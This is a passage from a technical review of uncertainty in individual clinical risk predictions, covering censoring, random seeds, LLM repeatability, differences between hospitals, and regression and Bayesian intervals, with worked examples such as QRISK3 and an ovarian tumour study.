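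*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) widened the comparison to 19 techniques, using the records of 3.66 million patients from 391 English general practices. The models' c-statistics were all about 0.87. Among patients with a QRISK3 risk of 9.5–10.5%, a random forest gave risks from 2.9% to 9.2% and a neural network from 2.4% to 7.2%. QRISK3 put 223,815 patients above a threshold of 7.5%, and 57.8% of them would fall below it under another model.

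That percentage results partly from how some models treated patients who left the study early, known as censored patients. If someone moves to another practice after three years, nobody knows whether they had a heart attack in the next seven. QRISK3 and other survival models count each patient only for the time under observation. Ordinary logistic regression and most machine learning methods need a yes-or-no outcome for everyone, so for these models Li and colleagues recorded censored patients as having had no event.

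Suppose 1,000 patients have a ten-year risk of 10%, their events are spread evenly over the decade, and half of them move away after five years. The 500 who stay have 50 events, and the 500 who leave have 25 before they go. A model that treats patients who left without an event as event-free for all ten years will estimate the risk at 7.5% (75/1,000). Excluding those patients instead raises the estimate to 14% (75/525).

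Censoring was very common in the real data. When Li and colleagues excluded everyone who left before ten years without an event, only 0.45 million patients remained. As expected with so much censoring, the disagreement was mostly in one direction. For 95% of patients, the neural network's estimate was between 23.2 percentage points lower and 0.1 points higher than QRISK3's. Only 13.6% of the patients at or below the 7.5% threshold on QRISK3 would move above it under another model.

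The random forest spread patients with a QRISK3 risk near 10% over a threefold range, whereas a uniform underestimate would have moved them all to about the same lower value. Some of that spread may also come from censoring, since younger patients were more likely to leave their practice, and some from sampling, since Li and colleagues trained each kind of machine learning model on 100 different samples. But the estimates remained just as variable when they removed the censored patients, and the same algorithm gave different risks in different software packages. The study is good evidence that modelling choices affect individual risk estimates, but the 57.8% overstates how much estimates from competent models differ.

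Ledger, Ceusters and colleagues (2023), in *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy*, avoided the problem of censoring because surgery established whether each tumour was malignant. They trained six kinds of model on 5,909 women and tested them on another 3,199. With all nine predictors, the models distinguished benign from malignant tumours with c-statistics between 0.89 and 0.92. For 29% of the women, the highest and lowest of the six estimated probabilities of a benign tumour were at least 20 percentage points apart.

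This range depends on the two most extreme models for each woman, and the support vector machine was much less well calibrated than the others. Comparing the models in pairs is fairer. Doctors refer women to a cancer centre when the risk of malignancy is at least 10%. The neural network and a gradient boosting model gave estimates on opposite sides of this threshold for only 3% of women. For the neural network and the support vector machine, the figure was 30% when the researchers left out the blood marker CA125. Barreñada and colleagues later extended the comparison on ovarian tumours to 59,400 models.

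At the 10% threshold, all six models had almost the same net benefit, a measure that counts correct referrals and subtracts a penalty for unnecessary ones. Ledger and colleagues think the main purpose of a prediction model is to improve decisions for the population as a whole, and by that standard the choice between these models hardly matters. They still consider the differences for individual women important, because a woman may be referred under one model but not another.

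### Random starting weights and the order of the patients

A neural network can give a patient a different risk when it is retrained with the same data and method. Training starts from random weights. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss for a small group of patients, called a mini-batch, and moves on to the next group. It usually goes through the whole training sample many times in random order. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the patients.

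In plain logistic regression, the loss has a single lowest point, and a standard solver reaches it from any starting values. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and the random seed influences which one training ends up near.

To measure the effect of the seed, Miller and Blume added a second experiment to their simulation, in which they trained each kind of model 100 times on the same sample with different seeds. For each patient, they calculated the width of the 95% range and the decision flip rate, which is the share of all pairs of refitted models that put the patient on opposite sides of the risk threshold. If 30 of the 100 models place a patient above the threshold, 30 × 70 = 2,100 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, and the flip rate is 0.42. An even split gives the maximum, just over 0.5.

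The paper describes the variation from random seeds alone as "comparable in magnitude" to the variation from new training samples. The table compares the two kinds of width for patients with true risks between 0.4 and 0.5.

| Model | New samples of 500 | Seeds only, 500 | New samples of 5,000 | Seeds only, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard solver | 0.260 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
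| Logistic regression, mini-batches | 0.240 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Neural network, 281 weights | 0.389 | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
| Neural network, 33,841 weights | 0.491 | 0.137 | 0.154 | 0.093 |

"Comparable" is too strong for the results with 500 patients. Changing the seed produced ranges just over a quarter as wide as changing the sample did, and between 10% and 28% as wide at other levels of risk. The flip rates differed even more. For the larger network, the rate was 0.40 with new samples and 0.06 with new seeds.

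The description fits better with 5,000 patients, where the seed ranges of the two networks were 54% to 65% as wide as the sampling ranges at every level of risk. A tenfold increase in data cut variation from sampling by about two thirds but variation from seeds by only about one third. In large datasets, the seed may therefore account for much of the remaining instability.

Miller and Blume attribute the seed effect to models with far more weights than training patients, but their results for logistic regression suggest another cause. The regression had only six weights and a single best solution, and it did not vary with the seed when they used the standard solver. When they trained it with mini-batches, it did vary, and with 5,000 patients it varied more than either network. A likely explanation is that the mini-batch updates kept moving the weights around the best solution without settling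 on it. If so, smaller steps near the end of training could remove some of the variation without reducing accuracy.

Miller and Blume repeated the experiment on the GUSTO-I heart attack data, where neural networks were again less stable than logistic regression. Most of the variation affected high-risk patients. Because the threshold was only about 7%, these patients' estimates could vary widely without crossing it. The models' similar accuracy means little in these data, since a model that predicted survival for everyone would be correct for about 93% of patients.

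Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, examined how random starting weights affect predictions from medical images. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiment from the best in their group. The 50 networks did not all agree on between 1.2% of images, for one design on blood cells, and 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. Some of the networks may not have been equally good, though, because accuracy differed by up to 16% within one breast ultrasound group and the test set was too small to establish whether that difference was real.

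Larger networks were sometimes more stable. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a network of 5.3 million weights with one of 19.5 million, accuracy on breast ultrasound rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On datasets where the larger network was no more accurate, stability barely changed. More flexibility can therefore reduce disagreement if it helps the model find a real pattern that a simpler model misses. This could not happen in Miller and Blume's simulation. Developers can also reduce disagreement by averaging several networks trained with different seeds.

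### Risks from health record models and language models

Some newer models use random numbers each time they estimate a risk. A generative health record model, for example, learns from sequences of coded events, such as test results and prescriptions, to predict the next event in a patient's record. It estimates the risk of an outcome by simulating many possible futures for the patient and calculating the share in which that outcome occurs.

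If the model's own probability is 10%, 100 simulated futures will usually give an estimate between 5% and 16%. Rare events are harder to estimate. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an outcome that affects one patient in 10,000. A patient with ten times the average risk will have no event in 100 simulated futures about 90% of the time, and so receive the same estimate of zero as most other patients.

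Their solution is to use the probabilities that the model calculates at each step of a simulation. One of their two methods, REACH, prevents the event from happening in the simulated future but records the probability p that the model gave it at each step. The risk from that future is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

and the final estimate is the average over several futures. Solo and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer on average and never varies more than simple counting with the same number of futures. In records from two hospital systems, it typically needed about a third as much simulation to match the c-statistic of 100 futures, and for dangerously high sodium in one of them it needed about one eightieth. It saved nothing for admissions to intensive care in the same system. The method removes only the noise from simulation, so retraining the model could still change a patient's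 risk.

Large language models also generate text partly at random, one word or word fragment at a time. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* distinguishes repeatability, the agreement between answers under identical conditions, from reproducibility, the agreement when conditions such as the user or the set-up change.

*From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tested how consistently language models judged treatments for cancers with mutations that cause drug resistance. The share of resistant cases in which a model endorsed the drug changed by at most 4.8 percentage points between repeats. But three repeats gave the same answer in only 75.6% to 88.8% of individual cases, depending on the model. These were yes-or-no judgements, so they do not show how much a numerical risk estimate would vary.

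Changing the prompt can shift a model's answers more systematically. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) used 14,164 real records of cancer patients to predict death within 90 days of leaving hospital. Without examples, the language model predicted death too often. Adding the notes and outcomes of similar patients to the prompt made it predict death less often but did not improve its ranking of patients by risk. Adjusting the threshold for the original prompt raised accuracy more than adding the examples did, so the examples had mainly changed how often the model predicted death, which recalibration can correct.

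In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four language models to give numerical scores for the risk of psychiatric hospital admission for 50 invented patients, using four prompts and repeating each request five times. They then added up to 50 supposedly irrelevant details, such as eye colour or a favourite season, five at a time. The scores moved away from their original values in most combinations of model and prompt, and the first five details had the largest effect. GPT-4o mini's scores changed under every prompt, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's changed under only one.

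The size of this effect is uncertain. Panda and colleagues measured the absolute difference between a patient's average score with and without the extra details. Scores vary randomly between requests, so this difference would be greater than zero even if the details had no influence, which could explain part of the jump after the first five details. A fairer comparison would measure how far the score moves when the original request is repeated. Some of the details, such as exercise and relationship status, could also be relevant to mental health. Panda and colleagues prompted the models to leave out baseline risk, so the scores were not probabilities that a doctor could compare with a threshold.

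Studies that ask each question only once cannot detect this variation. *Large Language Models Versus Clinicians in Predicting Recovery*, a study of sudden hearing loss, used one prompt and one run per model. It acknowledges that its confidence intervals reflect only the choice of patients, and that the same request may produce a different prediction later because companies keep updating their models.

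## Uncertainty from measurement and population, and how the sources compare

Applicability uncertainty comes from differences in measurement, data handling and population, so a larger training sample from the same source does not reduce it.

### Different measurements and definitions

A predictor's weight in a regression model depends on how the training hospitals measured that predictor. Suppose a blood marker has a weight of 0.5 per unit, and a new hospital's laboratory reports values one unit higher for the same blood. Every patient's linear predictor then rises by 0.5, and an estimate that would have been 20% becomes 29%.

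Doctors' judgements vary too. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Wells score for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. One item is the doctor's opinion on whether an embolism is more likely than other diagnoses. Agreement between doctors on this item had a kappa of 0.50, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If two doctors with that kappa each answer yes for half of a group of patients, they will disagree about one patient in four. If a yes triples the odds of an embolism, such a patient could have an estimated risk of 15% with one doctor and 35% with the other.

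More accurate measurement does not always improve risk estimates. Random error in a predictor's recorded values in the training data weakens its association with the outcome, so the predictor gets a smaller weight in the model. If half the variance of the recorded values is error, the weight will be roughly half what it would be with exact values. A hospital that measures the predictor exactly will then get estimates that are too close to the average, too low for high-risk patients and too high for low-risk ones.

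Images can carry information about the hospital as well as the patient. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, pain and recent falls, the c-statistic fell to 0.67. When the patients were also matched on the scanner and the urgency of the X-ray request, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than chance. The network had apparently learned which scanners and levels of urgency went with fractures, and that pattern may not hold in another hospital.

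The definition of the outcome affects everyone's estimated risk. In 27 studies of models that predict delirium, researchers diagnosed it with at least ten different methods, from bedside questionnaires to a later review of the notes, and some checked patients several times a day. More frequent checks find more cases, so a model whose developers checked patients more often will give the same patient a higher risk than a model whose developers checked less often. Both models can be right about delirium as their developers defined it.

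### Missing values

When a predictor value is missing, the QRISK calculators use the average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, so a man with an unmeasured but very high cholesterol ratio receives the same risk estimate as a man with an average one. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, fewer than 40% of patients had a recorded cholesterol ratio. The researchers calculated risks from one extended model twice, first replacing missing values with averages and then with plausible values drawn at random based on each patient's other characteristics. Among men with a QRISK2 risk of 7–8%, 4% crossed the 10% statin threshold with the averages and 9% with the drawn values.

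A missing value can also carry information about the patient. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) uses the term selective measurement for cases where the decision to record a predictor depends on the patient's own characteristics or disease. Suppose doctors in one hospital skip a blood test when an ovarian tumour looks harmless. A model trained there may associate a missing result with lower risk. In a hospital that skips the test to save money, a missing result is unrelated to the patient's risk, but the model will still lower its risk estimate.

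Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested how well such information carries over between hospitals. Pike trained models to predict death in hospital on 7,762 intensive care patients from one institution, then applied them to 43,878 patients from 204 hospitals in another database. Adding trends in heart rate, blood pressure and other measurements to the latest values raised the c-statistic in those hospitals from 0.790 to 0.819. Adding the timing and frequency of the measurements did not improve it further (0.818), although this had raised the c-statistic from 0.870 to 0.876 in later patients at the original institution.

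### Different patients, treatments and periods

Hospitals differ in case mix, the kinds of patients they see. These differences can bias a model's estimates because its predictors rarely capture all the relevant ones. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 hospitals, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Age and tumour size explain some of the gap. But doctors also refer patients because of things they notice that aren't among the predictors, so two women with the same predictor values can have different true risks if they are seen at different kinds of hospital. If the predictors explained none of the gap, a woman with a 10% risk at an ordinary hospital would have a 26% risk at a cancer centre.

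Event rates also differ between places of the same kind. Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2019), in *Do population-level risk prediction models … reliably predict individual risks?*, used the records of 3.6 million patients from 392 English general practices. They kept QRISK3's weights but let each practice multiply its patients' event rates by its own factor. The logarithms of these factors had a standard deviation of about 0.175, so 95% of practices had a factor between 0.71 and 1.41. For a patient with a ten-year risk of 10%, this gives

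1 − 0.9^0.71 = 7.2%  and  1 − 0.9^1.41 = 13.8%

which almost exactly matches the range of 7.2% to 13.7% that Li and colleagues found. The c-statistic hardly changed, from 0.850 to 0.852. In simulations without any real differences between practices, the standard deviation was only 0.01, so chance explains little of the variation. Differences in record keeping may explain more of it. Some practices had no body mass index for 19% of patients and others for 60%, and a practice factor cannot separate healthier patients from less complete records.

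Differences between countries can be much larger. Van Calster and colleagues report a test of a model that predicts death from COVID-19 in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, and the 95% prediction interval for a new setting was 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted.

Risks change over time as treatment changes. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, the observed death rate fell from 4.1% in 2001 to 2.8% in 2011, while EuroSCORE's average estimate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Surgical care had improved, and surgeons may have become more willing to operate on frail patients. The c-statistic showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only this measure would have missed the growing overestimation.

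In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, calendar year changed risk estimates more than any other single factor. The rate of cardiovascular events fell by about 4% a year. Over ten years, this multiplies the rate by 0.96¹⁰ = 0.66, which turns a 10% risk into 6.8%. The trend continued among people taking statins, so wider statin use cannot fully explain it. Changes in record keeping may have contributed.

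### The ovarian tumour study

Barreñada and colleagues measured how much each source of uncertainty adds to one patient's risk. They set aside 100 women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour in Leuven, Belgium, and estimated each woman's risk of cancer with tens of thousands of models. Their preferred model was a logistic regression with six predictors: age, the tumour's largest diameter, the proportion of solid tissue, the blood marker CA125, tumours on both ovaries, and small growths with blood flow inside the tumour. They then varied four things:

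- **Modelling:** 33 variations, made up of 27 regressions and 6 tree-based models. The regressions differed in how they treated continuous predictors, whether they dropped weak ones and whether they used a ridge penalty. The random forests and gradient boosting models differed mainly in the depth of their trees.
- **Data:** 6 variations, from two definitions of tumour size and three ways to handle missing CA125 values.
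- **Population:** training patients from Leuven, Rome or Malmö. The share of malignant tumours was 37%, 50% and 23% respectively.
- **Sampling:** 100 random training samples for every combination.

This makes 33 × 6 × 3 × 100 = 59,400 models for each size of training sample. In the table, the 95% range is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a woman's estimates. Decision uncertainty is the share of models that disagree with the majority about whether her risk reaches 10%, so it cannot exceed 0.5. All values are averages.

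| What varied | Training patients | 95% range | Decision uncertainty | C-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling alone | 400 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Sampling alone | 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Sampling alone | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| All four sources | 400 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| All four sources | 2,000 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| All four sources | 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

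Training on 25 times as many patients reduced the range of risk estimates due to sampling by four fifths, but reduced the range due to all sources by only about a sixth. Even with 10,000 training patients, the range due to all sources was 0.06 wide for one woman and 0.98 wide for another.

The "sampling alone" rows use only the preferred regression, whereas the other rows include tree-based models. The supplement separates the sources for each kind of model. These are the average 95% ranges with 10,000 training patients:

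| What varied | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample (100) | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Definitions and missing data (6) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Hospital (3) | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Modelling choices alone gave a range of 0.18 across all 33 variations and 0.11 across the 27 regressions. Sampling had therefore become the smallest source of uncertainty for regression. For the tree-based models, sampling uncertainty was still at least as large as the differences between hospitals, so it accounts for part of the 0.39, though the first table does not show it separately.

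### How far to trust the spread

The large training samples were synthetic because Barreñada and colleagues had only about 1,000 real patients per hospital. They trained a program on each hospital's data and used it to generate 100,000 artificial patients. With 400 real patients, the average ranges were the same as in the first table, 0.22 and 0.46. The results for 10,000 patients come only from synthetic data.

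Synthetic patients add no information about a hospital. Any chance pattern among the real patients from Rome also appears in the synthetic ones, and the study counts it as a difference between hospitals. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so regressions trained on 1,000 real patients would have a 95% range of roughly 0.14. The 95% range of three values is typically about 40% as wide as that of many values, so three hospitals with identical populations would still produce a range of about 0.06. The observed range of 0.11 suggests that the hospitals do differ, but by less than it seems. However, the true spread among many hospitals is wider, because three cannot show the full variation.

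The width of the ranges also depends on the event rate. Under the p(1 − p) rule, the same variation in the linear predictor gives a range about five times as wide at a risk of 37% as at 5%. Ranges for rare outcomes would therefore be narrower, though decisions could still vary if the threshold were also low. The 100 test patients were also not quite typical, since 49 had cancer. However, every model started from the same six candidate predictors, and letting the candidates differ between models would probably have widened the ranges.

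A more serious objection is that the study gives good and bad modelling choices equal weight. Some of the regressions reduce age and tumour size to "above or below the median", which discards most of the information. One method fills in missing CA125 values with the median among patients with the same outcome, which nobody knows before surgery. C-statistics above 0.95 appeared only when the researchers varied how they handled the data, which suggests that this method leaked the outcome into some models. A competent team would also have rejected the worst model trained on 10,000 patients, which had a c-statistic of 0.83 and did more harm at the 10% threshold than treating every woman alike.

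Equal weighting therefore exaggerates how much careful developers would disagree. The frequency of each estimate also depends on how many variations of each kind the researchers included, so the range of 0.39 cannot be read as an interval with a 95% chance of containing the true risk. Barreñada and colleagues point out that poor practices are common in published models, so the wide range may fairly represent the uncertainty for a doctor who does not know how a model was made. The main finding still holds in a stricter comparison. With the preferred regression and 10,000 patients, changing only the training hospital shifted a woman's estimated risk more than twice as much as changing the sample.

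### Changing the database or the outcome definition

Reps, Rijnbeek and Ryan (2025), in *Can we develop real-world prognostic models using observational healthcare data?*, studied applicability on a much larger scale. They used seven databases of insurance claims and health records to predict nine outcomes within a year, including heart attack, stroke and appendicitis. They tried three or four definitions of each outcome. For example, one definition of heart attack accepted any diagnosis code for it, while another accepted only a code from a hospital stay. They also varied when the prediction started, using a patient's first visit of 2017, a flu vaccination or 1 January.

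This gave 475 lasso regressions, which the researchers applied to the test data for every other combination of database, definition and starting point. Their main results cover the 237 models with at least 1,000 events in the training data. Within one database, changing the outcome definition or starting point barely changed the c-statistic but did change calibration and individual risks. Changing the database made all three unstable. In an earlier version of the experiment, Markus, Rijnbeek and Reps (2022) found that the lasso also selected quite different predictors when the database or definition changed.

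Some of this instability is expected. If a third of recorded heart attacks have no code from a hospital stay, a model that predicts only those with a hospital code should give risks about a third lower, but the order of the patients may hardly change. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* similarly found that cardiovascular models performed about as well when they predicted slightly different outcomes from those they were built for. All of the models overestimated risk in the general population.

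Reps and colleagues did not recalibrate any model on the new data, so they could not say how much of the instability this simple correction would remove. They also did not compare the instability with the variation between models trained on different samples from the same database. The study therefore does not separate applicability uncertainty from sampling uncertainty.

### What can reduce it

Standard definitions help when clinicians disagree about terms or procedures. In one study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% depending on the clinician. A survey found that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy and that some asked about it more thoroughly than others. Specialists have had agreed terms for describing these tumours on ultrasound since 2000, and researchers have defined common data elements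 for brain injury. Standards work best when doctors collect the data for the study itself, because they cannot redo past examinations under a new protocol.

Developers can use multicentre data to see which patterns hold across hospitals. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* explains that data from a single centre cannot show how much predictor effects vary between centres. With data from several centres, developers can leave out one hospital at a time, train the model on the rest and test it on the one left out. They can also include hospital type as a predictor.

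Pike's study suggests that the variety of the training data matters as well as its size. With training data from the database of many hospitals, the timing and frequency of measurements did improve predictions, both in hospitals left out of training and at the original institution. The improvement at the original institution remained after Pike cut the training sample to 7,762 patients, the same number as before.

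A model developed on multicentre data can still be inaccurate in some hospitals. Barreñada, Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling*, examined an ovarian cancer model that already included hospital type as a predictor. In their data, the share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72% across centres. They warn that a model can overestimate risk in the average hospital and underestimate it in a particular one. Lowering the estimates to correct the average would then make them worse in that hospital.

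Local updating uses the hospital's own outcomes. The simplest version, recalibration, keeps the model's weights and adjusts the total:

new LP = a + b × LP

The constant a corrects estimates that are too high or too low overall, and b corrects estimates that are too extreme or too moderate. In the last year of the EuroSCORE data, lowering the average estimate from 7.6% to 2.8% would mean multiplying the odds by about 0.35. An estimate of 20% would then become about 8%. Recalibration cannot correct the weight of a single predictor that a hospital measures differently. The developers have to retrain the model to do that.

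Updating also brings back estimation uncertainty, because a single hospital has few events. The variance of a locally estimated correction to the log event rate is roughly 1 divided by the number of events. In Li and colleagues' data, the variance between practices was 0.175² = 0.031, so a practice needs about 33 events before its own correction is more accurate than no correction. The average practice had 266 events over ten years, but one in twenty had 17 or fewer. A model with practice factors handles this by pulling the corrections for small practices towards the average.

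Updating a model is hardest when doctors already act on its estimates. Suppose they treat every patient with an estimated risk of 20%, and the treatment prevents a quarter of the events. The observed rate will be 15%, and recalibration will lower future estimates to match. But 15% is the risk with treatment, and a doctor who reads it as the risk without treatment may withhold treatment from similar patients, whose untreated risk is still 20%.

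## Intervals from regression formulas and Bayesian models

Most developers have only one training sample, so they cannot directly see how much their estimates would vary across other samples. For logistic regression, a formula that dates back to R. A. Fisher's 1922 work estimates this variation from the single sample. Bayesian models use a different method to produce similar intervals and can also include outside knowledge. Both methods measure only estimation uncertainty.

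### From the weights to an interval for one patient

Write a patient's predictor values as a row x = (1, x₁, x₂, …), where the 1 goes with the constant b₀. A training patient with risk p adds information about the weights in proportion to p(1 − p), because an outcome that was nearly certain in advance teaches little. The information per patient is the average over the training population:

I = average of p(1 − p) x′x

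Here x′x is the square table (matrix) of all products of two values in x. Inverting the matrix I and dividing by the number of training patients n gives the covariance matrix of the weights:

covariance matrix = I⁻¹ / n

Its diagonal holds the variance of each weight. The other entries are covariances, which show whether errors in two weights tend to go in the same or opposite directions. If the model has only a constant, I is p(1 − p) and the variance is 1/(np(1 − p)), the same as the earlier formula for a simple event rate.

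The linear predictor LP is a weighted sum, so its variance follows from the covariance matrix:

variance of LP = x I⁻¹ x′ / n

The 95% interval for LP is

LP ± 1.96 × √(x I⁻¹ x′ / n)

and the logistic formula converts both ends to risks. Working on this scale, also called the logit scale, keeps the limits between 0 and 1.

### The foot ulcer model worked through

Riley and colleagues applied the formula to the foot ulcer model, which gives the risk over two years:

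LP = −3.81 + 1.11 (foot insensitive to touch) + 0.70 (missing foot pulse) + 1.95 (previous ulcer or amputation)

They also list how common each of the eight combinations of signs is, which is enough to calculate the covariance matrix. With 453 training patients, it is approximately:

| | Constant | Insensitive | Missing pulse | Previous ulcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.131 | −0.077 | −0.073 | −0.042 |
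| Insensitive | −0.077 | 0.199 | −0.012 | −0.064 |
| Missing pulse | −0.073 | −0.012 | 0.184 | 0.000 |
| Previous ulcer | −0.042 | −0.064 | 0.000 | 0.221 |

A patient with all three signs has x = (1, 1, 1, 1), so the variance of LP is the sum of all 16 entries, or 0.20 (x I⁻¹ x′ is about 91 before dividing by 453). The standard error is the square root of 0.20, or 0.45. The patient's LP is −3.81 + 1.11 + 0.70 + 1.95 = −0.05, which corresponds to a risk of 0.49. The limits for LP are −0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.45, or −0.93 and 0.83, which convert to the risks of 0.28 and 0.70 given earlier.

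A patient with none of the signs has x = (1, 0, 0, 0), so only the constant's variance of 0.131 contributes to the uncertainty. The estimated risk is 0.022, with an interval from 0.011 to 0.043. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, as it usually does for low risks.

Adding up only the four variances would give a total of 0.73 and an interval from 0.15 to 0.84 for the patient with all three signs. Including the covariances makes the interval much narrower because errors in the constant and the weights partly cancel. When unusually many patients without any signs develop ulcers by chance, the constant comes out too high and the weights for the signs come out too low.

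Readers can work out the variances from a published table of odds ratios with confidence intervals, but not the covariances. Riley and colleagues, in their paper on the uncertainty of risk estimates, therefore want developers to release the covariance matrix or equivalent information with the model. For the foot ulcer model, this would mean publishing ten more numbers.

### What the formula requires

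The formula works only if there are enough events for the errors in the weights to be roughly normally distributed. In a small sample, every patient with a previous ulcer might happen to develop another. No finite weight for a previous ulcer then fits best, and the standard error of that weight becomes meaningless.

The equation must also have the right form, and a larger sample does not correct a wrong form. With 45,300 training patients, the interval for the patient with all three signs would be only about 0.04 wide, even if the estimate was too low because the signs reinforced each other.

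Developers must also have fixed the predictors before looking at the outcomes. The missing pulse, for example, has a weight of 0.70 and a standard error of √0.184 = 0.43. If developers keep only predictors that are statistically significant at the 5% level, they will keep the pulse only when its estimated weight is above about 1.96 × 0.43 = 0.84, which happens in roughly 37% of samples of this size. Otherwise they drop it, which sets its weight to zero. The final weight is therefore either zero or at least 20% too large. A formula applied to the final equation doesn't account for this selection. If the developers dropped the pulse, the formula calculates the interval as though the pulse were known to have no effect.

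In *Inference for the Case Probability in High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Guo, Rakshit and colleagues (2020) simulated data with 500 candidate predictors, ten of which affected the outcome. They selected predictors with a lasso, refitted an ordinary logistic regression with those predictors on the same data, and calculated nominal 95% intervals with the usual formula. For a patient with a true probability of 0.73, the intervals contained that value in only 68% of samples of 200 people. Tripling the sample size raised coverage to just 70%. When all 500 predictors had some effect but most effects were tiny, coverage was between 58% and 71%.

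Their own method starts from the lasso estimate, corrects its bias for the patient in question and then calculates a variance. Its intervals contained the true probability of 0.73 in 95% to 98% of samples, but with 200 people they were 0.88 wide on average, compared with 0.42 for the faulty intervals. With so many candidate variables and so few patients, a valid interval for this patient was too wide to be informative. A second patient had the same true probability but values close to zero on the 490 useless variables, so mistaken weights for those variables could hardly affect the estimate, and the valid intervals were only 0.34 wide. Few clinical models start with 500 candidates for 200 patients, so the damage from selection is probably smaller in most cases.

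### Why penalties break the formula

Penalties make the formula's intervals unreliable even when every predictor stays in the model. The formula measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, but it doesn't account for the penalty's shift in the average estimate. Suppose a penalty lowers the LP of the patient with all three signs by 0.25 on average and reduces its standard error from 0.45 to 0.35. The estimate improves slightly, because its typical error falls from 0.45 to √(0.25² + 0.35²) = 0.43. But an interval of ±1.96 × 0.35 around the shifted estimate would contain the true value only 89% of the time, rather than 95%.

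Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, point out that the formula also treats the strength of a ridge or lasso penalty as fixed. Developers usually choose that strength by testing several values on parts of the training data, so another sample would have led to another strength. With the lasso, a weight may also be exactly zero in many samples and well away from zero in the rest, and no normal distribution can describe that pattern.

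### The Bayesian route

Bayesian analysis makes the shrinkage part of the uncertainty calculation. The developers first state a prior, a probability distribution for the weights before seeing the data. They then multiply it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outcomes for each possible set of weights:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The posterior is a distribution over whole sets of weights. A computer usually draws several thousand sets from it and calculates the patient's risk with each one. The resulting risks form the patient's uncertainty distribution, and the credible interval spans the middle 95% of them.

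Given the model and the prior, the patient's risk has a 95% probability of lying in the 95% credible interval. A 95% confidence interval has a less direct meaning. Across repeated samples, 95% of intervals calculated in the same way would contain the true value. In practice the two intervals can be almost identical. With a flat prior, which treats all values of the weights as equally plausible, the posterior is approximately the normal distribution behind the regression formula. Anyone who accepts a flat prior can therefore read the CRASH interval as a credible interval.

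Other priors pull the weights towards the values that the developers consider plausible. If we look at one weight in isolation and use a normal prior centred on zero, the posterior average is

estimated weight × prior variance / (prior variance + sampling variance)

A prior variance of 0.5 for the log odds ratio means the developers are 95% sure that the odds ratio is between 1/4 and 4. For the missing pulse, the posterior mean of the log odds ratio is 0.70 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.184) = 0.51, which lowers the odds ratio from 2.0 to 1.7. The standard error falls from 0.43 to 0.37. With ten times as many patients, the sampling variance would be 0.018 and the posterior mean 0.68, so the prior would hardly matter.

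Some priors are equivalent to adding imaginary patients to the data. The log-F(2,2) prior, for example, adds two records for each predictor, one with the event and one without. Each record has a value of 1 for that predictor and 0 for everything else, including the constant. This prior puts 95% probability on an odds ratio between 1/39 and 39, so it treats only extreme effects as unlikely.

A prior can also include results from earlier studies. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) notes that such knowledge reduces the uncertainty of predictions. The narrower interval is justified only if the earlier patients resemble the new ones. If the earlier patients came from a hospital that measured a predictor differently, the prior would pull that predictor's weight towards the wrong value while also narrowing the interval.

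### How much the prior matters with 27 deaths

Sadatsafavi and Riley tried several priors on a random sample of 500 GUSTO-I patients, 27 of whom died. They calculated the risk of death for Sam, a 61-year-old with damage to the lower wall of the heart, a pulse of 100, a systolic blood pressure of 83 and no previous heart attack. The "equation" column gives the risk calculated from the single best set of weights, and the next column gives the average of Sam's uncertainty distribution.

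| Prior | Risk from the equation | Posterior mean risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.011 to 0.085 |
| Jeffreys (mild, no settings to choose) | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.013 to 0.091 |
| Log-F(2,2) | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.014 to 0.090 |
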